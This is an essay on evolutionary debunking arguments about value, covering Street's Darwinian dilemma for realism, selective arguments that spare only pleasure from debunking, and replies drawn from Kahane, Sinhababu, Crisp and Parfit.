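Beliefs about what is good for its own sake are especially vulnerable to evolutionary explanations. Most people, if asked why pain is bad, can say only that it seems bad. If the origin of that impression discredits it, they have nothing else to appeal to. But the argument only challenges whether such beliefs are justified, so friendship may still be good for its own sake even if nobody is justified in believing it.

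### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses this kind of argument against *realists*, who think some things are good or bad independently of people's evaluative attitudes, including those they would have after reflection.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A creature that counted danger to its life as a reason for doing something would soon die. Selection worked on simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than on beliefs such as "I should help those who help me", which people probably don't inherit. These tendencies then shaped what people came to believe. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another male's infants was called for, and our considered moral views would probably be different too. Street accepts that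 culture and reflection have also changed our values.

Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about what is good. If they say there is no relation, then our values could match that truth only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that reflection would not solve this problem, because we reflect on values by testing some of our value judgements against others. If most of those judgements were wrong to begin with, we would be mostly testing mistaken judgements against other mistaken ones.

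Realists might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what is good. Street calls this the *tracking account* and thinks it is bad science because a simpler explanation is available. Her *adaptive link account* says that value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. Defenders of the tracking account have to add independent truths about value and explain how recognising them helped anyone to survive, since failing to notice such a truth can't injure an animal the way failing to notice a fire can. They also have trouble explaining why people so readily think that outsiders deserve worse treatment, a view many now believe is false.

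Street concludes that we should give up realism, since realists must accept either that most of our value judgements are probably wrong or that selection tracked the truth about value. Her argument gives no advantage to monists, because it threatens a realist's belief that pleasure is good as much as the belief that friendship is good. She finds a hidden unity in the "disparate mishmash" of things people value, because valuing them tended to help our ancestors reproduce. But this unity is a shared evolutionary cause, which many different goods could have.

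### Sparing only pleasure

A hedonist who is also a realist needs a more selective argument:

1. Evolution explains why people believe that achievement, kinship and knowledge are good for their own sake.
2. They would believe this whether or not it was true.
3. So they are not justified in believing it.
4. But people know directly from experience that pleasure is good and pain is bad.
5. So pleasure is the only thing they are justified in believing to be good for its own sake.

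Philosophers who argue this way defend different claims. Roger Crisp defends hedonism about well-being, which is a view about what is good *for* a person. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2006) argues that enjoyment has a special feeling tone, and treats the experience machine as one of the two main reasons for hedonism's decline. Crisp's answer to the experience machine is partly evolutionary. As Kahane's *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reconstructs it, evolution can explain why we value accomplishment and authenticity, and this casts some doubt on whether they are good apart from the enjoyment they bring. Kahane reports Crisp's suggestion that early societies that valued accomplishment did better than those that didn't. For example, a village that admires fine boats will probably have better boats and catch more fish, whether or not building a fine boat is good in itself.

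This is evolution among societies rather than genes, and it is only part of the case against achievement. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009) adds that personal achievement can seem unimportant from the perspective of eternity. It also says that achievement matters only if people are responsible for what they do, and only if it matters who brings something about as well as how well the world goes. It concedes that none of these doubts is decisive, and concludes only that hedonism is still "a live option".

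Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) think that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism and the special weight people give to their own families. But according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, they see no evolutionary explanation for the belief that we should promote everyone's good impartially. They conclude that we discovered this requirement by reason, a reliable general ability that evolved. They defend hedonism separately, building on Sidgwick's argument that only states of consciousness have ultimate value. Their evolutionary argument is therefore about *whose* good matters, and gives no direct reason to remove knowledge or beauty from a list of goods.

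Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* gives the version closest to the five steps. He measures the reliability of a process by the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. One reliable process is *phenomenal introspection*, or attending to what an experience is like. We learn from it that sounds have volume, and Sinhababu thinks we also learn from it that pleasure is good. He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which people had reason to trust about Jupiter's moons because it showed distant objects on Earth accurately.

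Sinhababu thinks that no other independent source of moral beliefs is reliable. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the processes behind such beliefs must have produced many errors. Natural selection also shaped these processes for survival and reproduction, and it would be a coincidence if they tracked moral truth too. He infers that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He adds that the simplest explanation is that pleasure and goodness are identical, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

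Sinhababu therefore relies on disagreement as well as evolution, and needs introspection to exempt pleasure from both arguments. He also differs from Crisp about where ethics should start. Crisp starts with what each of us has reason to do. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu objects that we can't observe norms about action.

### Pleasure and pain evolved too

Evolution can easily explain why injuries hurt, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. That alone doesn't undermine hedonism, because eyes evolved too and we still trust them. But evolution may also explain why we *believe* that pain is bad, which is a difficulty for hedonists. Kahane thinks that this belief, and the belief that pleasure is good, are among the most obvious candidates for debunking.

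A consistent debunker might even keep knowledge and reject pleasure. We can explain with much more confidence why people dislike being burned than why some of them think prime numbers are worth understanding. Crisp does have an evolutionary explanation of why people value accomplishment, but it is a conjecture about early societies and has much less support than the explanation of why we hate burns. Kahane speculates that if we removed all evolutionary influence from our values, we might have to replace our present attitudes to pleasure, pain, health and death with an "especially elevated" perfectionism.

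Kahane also doubts that reasoning can turn a discredited concern into a sound one. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him his backyard isn't special and he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for our relatives, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that impartial concern comes from reason, not from extending concern for relatives. Crisp disagrees with them in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016). He thinks egoism and impartial benevolence are equally open to debunking.

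Bramble defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by denying that we can easily debunk the belief that pleasure is good for us and pain is bad. One could support him by arguing that we don't need the belief to avoid harm. A child who touches a stove pulls her hand away because it hurts. She doesn't also need to believe that pain is bad, so selection may never have favoured that belief.

But Street can say that selection made us dislike pain, and that this dislike led us to believe that pain is bad. She doesn't claim that selection favoured such beliefs directly. The belief wouldn't be more trustworthy if it were an accident, either. Kahane points out that a trait that spread by chance is even more like the result of a coin flip. Hedonists therefore have to show that the belief has a good source, not just that selection didn't produce it.

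### Can the debunking stop partway?

Kahane grants that evolution probably doesn't explain all our value judgements directly, because they vary so much between and within cultures. If evolution has influenced some more than others, we should lower our confidence in each according to how much it was influenced. Someone might then become much less sure that she should favour her own relatives and only slightly less sure that knowledge is good. She would still have several values rather than one, though she would hold them less confidently.

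Kahane expects that if evolutionary debunking undermines some of our value judgements, it will undermine very many, including some of our most basic beliefs. He thinks the realistic possibilities are that it undermines none of them, all of them, or so many that what remains will resemble no familiar moral theory. He therefore rejects using such arguments piecemeal to debunk a rival's values while keeping one's own.

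This is a good objection to anyone who simply assumes that pleasure is exempt. It is weaker against Sinhababu, who gives an independent reason for treating pleasure differently. He thinks that we learn of pleasure's value through introspection, and that general doubts about the other sources of our value judgments don't extend to it. If he is right, it isn't arbitrary for his argument to spare pleasure.

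### Does introspection show that pain is bad?

A man with a toothache knows how it feels, but it is less clear that he thereby knows it is bad, in the sense that there is reason to end it. Carlsmith discusses the view that the value of pleasure is something beyond pleasure itself and can't be reduced to anything in the natural world. He argues that if this view is right, direct awareness of our feelings doesn't give us the right kind of access to their value.

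Sinhababu avoids this problem by identifying goodness with pleasure. If they are the same, anyone who notices her pleasure is noticing goodness. But we can notice something without knowing what it is identical to. People drank water for thousands of years without learning from its taste that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Likewise, a woman enjoying a bath may know exactly how pleasant it is and still need a reason to believe that pleasantness is goodness. Sinhababu can't defend his claim about introspection by appealing to this identity, because he infers the identity partly from that claim. Heathwood also notes that if several kinds of thing are good, goodness is harder to identify with any one natural property. So we can't assume the identity while we are still asking whether pleasure is the only good.

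Street thinks that realists who identify goodness with a natural property only postpone her dilemma. They still have to explain how humans came to know which natural property it is, if the answer doesn't depend on our attitudes.

The telescope comparison has a similar weakness. Introspection's success with sounds gives us reason to trust it about what other experiences are like. But Sinhababu thinks moral truths also concern what all possible beings should hope for, and it is hard to see how attending to one's own enjoyment of a bath could reveal such truths. Introspection is also less reliable than he suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists once trained people to report the basic elements of their experience, but the reports depended too much on each laboratory's training to settle whether pleasure and pain were specific sensations.

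A hedonist can fairly reply that someone in agony hardly needs training to know that agony is bad. No argument about our ancestors is likely to change that person's mind. But many parents are just as certain that their child's death would be bad, and they don't think it would be bad only because of the pain it would cause. If certainty is enough to protect the belief about agony, it should protect the belief about the child too. The hedonist could reject the parents' certainty because it is about something outside their own experience, but then she is relying on introspection again, not on how certain people are.

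Street also asks realists what they mean by "pain". They might mean a sensation that a creature could in principle enjoy. To test this answer, she imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in his leg. He has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he wants to walk, but it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. Some real patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it.

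Suppose instead that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it feels, without reflecting, that it is something to avoid. Street thinks pain's badness would then depend on an evaluative attitude, which realists deny. She makes the same argument about pleasure.

Realists can accept the second definition without conceding much. They can say that pain is bad partly because creatures dislike it, but that it is bad whatever anyone believes about it. A man with a toothache would still be badly off if he had convinced himself that pain didn't matter.

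This answer is less useful to a hedonist, though. If a sensation is bad because someone dislikes it, a hedonist who wants to remain a monist has to explain why dislike doesn't make other things bad too. A father, for example, may hate his daughter's illness as immediately as he hates his own toothache, and he hates the illness itself, not his feeling about it.

### From "unsupported" to "not good"

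Even if the whole selective argument succeeds, it shows only that pleasure is the one thing we are *justified* in believing to be good, not that nothing else is good. Sinhababu uses probabilities to get from the first claim to the second. He thinks that if all we know about a belief is how reliable its source is, the probability we give the belief should equal that reliability.

Suppose that an unreliable process has produced ten beliefs, each saying that something other than pleasure is good for its own sake. Suppose also that only 10% of the beliefs it produces are true. If the ten are independent, the probability that they are all false is

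$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So there would be about a 65% chance that at least one other thing is good. Monism would be more likely than not only if the process were less than about 7% reliable.

Sinhababu could reply that the ten beliefs aren't independent, because a process with no connection to moral truth may be wrong about all of them at once. He could also say that such a process will nearly always be wrong, since there are so many false things to believe about value. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the process is this unreliable. If half of humanity thinks genocide is permissible and half thinks it isn't, half of those beliefs are true.

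Curry and his colleagues found that people disagree much less about whether it is good to help kin or return favours, so Sinhababu has to rely more heavily on evolution to argue against beliefs like these.

### If values depend on our attitudes

Kahane notes that philosophers who use debunking arguments in ethics often don't notice that they are assuming realism. The complaint that selection doesn't track the truth about value makes sense only if that truth is independent of us. Bernard Williams rejected this assumption, so Kahane thinks he would have had no reason to be impressed by such arguments.

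Street thinks her own view escapes the dilemma in the same way. Evolution, along with many other causes, gave each of us a large set of evaluative attitudes. On her view, what is good depends on those attitudes, for example on which of them would survive if we tested them against one another. Breaking a leg is bad because we dislike it and the dislike survives reflection. Selection gave our ancestors that dislike, and they didn't have to detect an independent fact that breaking a leg was bad.

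People can still make mistakes on this view. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong about how to treat them if he would give up that belief after examining it alongside his other values.

The woman who learns why she loves knowledge therefore has no special reason to stop loving it. Her love of knowledge wasn't an attempt to detect an independent fact, so selection can't have made her miss one. She may dislike where it came from and give it up, as someone might give up a taste he picked up from advertisements. But she would then be rejecting it because of another of her attitudes, not because having evolved is a defect in itself. If she would endorse several values, several things are good by her standards.

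Oddly, someone might therefore have to change her list of goods because of an abstract argument about the nature of value. Suppose a realist accepts the selective argument and thinks that only pleasure is good. If she then stops being a realist, she loses that reason for rejecting friendship and knowledge as goods, although she has learned nothing new about either.

Some people will find it harder to accept that what is good could vary between species. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If those women still thought so after full reflection, someone who holds Street's view would struggle to say they had missed anything. A realist can say they are wrong, but then has to explain how we were lucky enough to evolve better values.

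### Wanting many things does not make them good

A pluralist can make the opposite mistake to the selective hedonist by arguing that food, friends, knowledge and our children's welfare are all good because evolution made us want them for their own sakes. This argument works only if everything evolution made us want in this way is good. By the same reasoning, humiliating a rival and favouring one's own group would also be good if evolution made us want them for their own sakes.

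People once had a reason to accept the missing premise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought we should have more confidence in a belief if we formed it naturally, before we could reason or learn it from others. Kahane points out that this makes sense if a good and all-knowing God gave us our natural beliefs, but not if they come from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce.

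Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, thought an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports the attitude nor counts against it. One of his examples is that people would rather have had a great pain in the past than have a smaller one in the future. Evolution can explain this preference, but Parfit thought it irrational for other reasons. He made one exception, for the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. An evolutionary explanation undermines that argument, since everyone would have the attitude whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks evolutionary explanations can undermine more than this, because some beliefs have only intuition to support them.

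Parfit's exception matters for pluralists who cite the wide agreement that Curry and his colleagues found. If selection would have led people everywhere to approve of helping their kin, whether or not it was good, their approval is weak evidence that helping kin is good. Hedonists face the same problem if they point out that nearly everyone hates pain.

Pluralists who don't think values depend on our attitudes therefore need arguments about the things they value, such as Ross's comparison of two universes with equal pleasure but unequal virtue. Someone who prefers the more virtuous universe has a reason to think that virtue is good, not just pleasure. She still relies on an intuition, and a debunker can ask where it came from, but she isn't arguing that virtue must be good because evolution made her want it.
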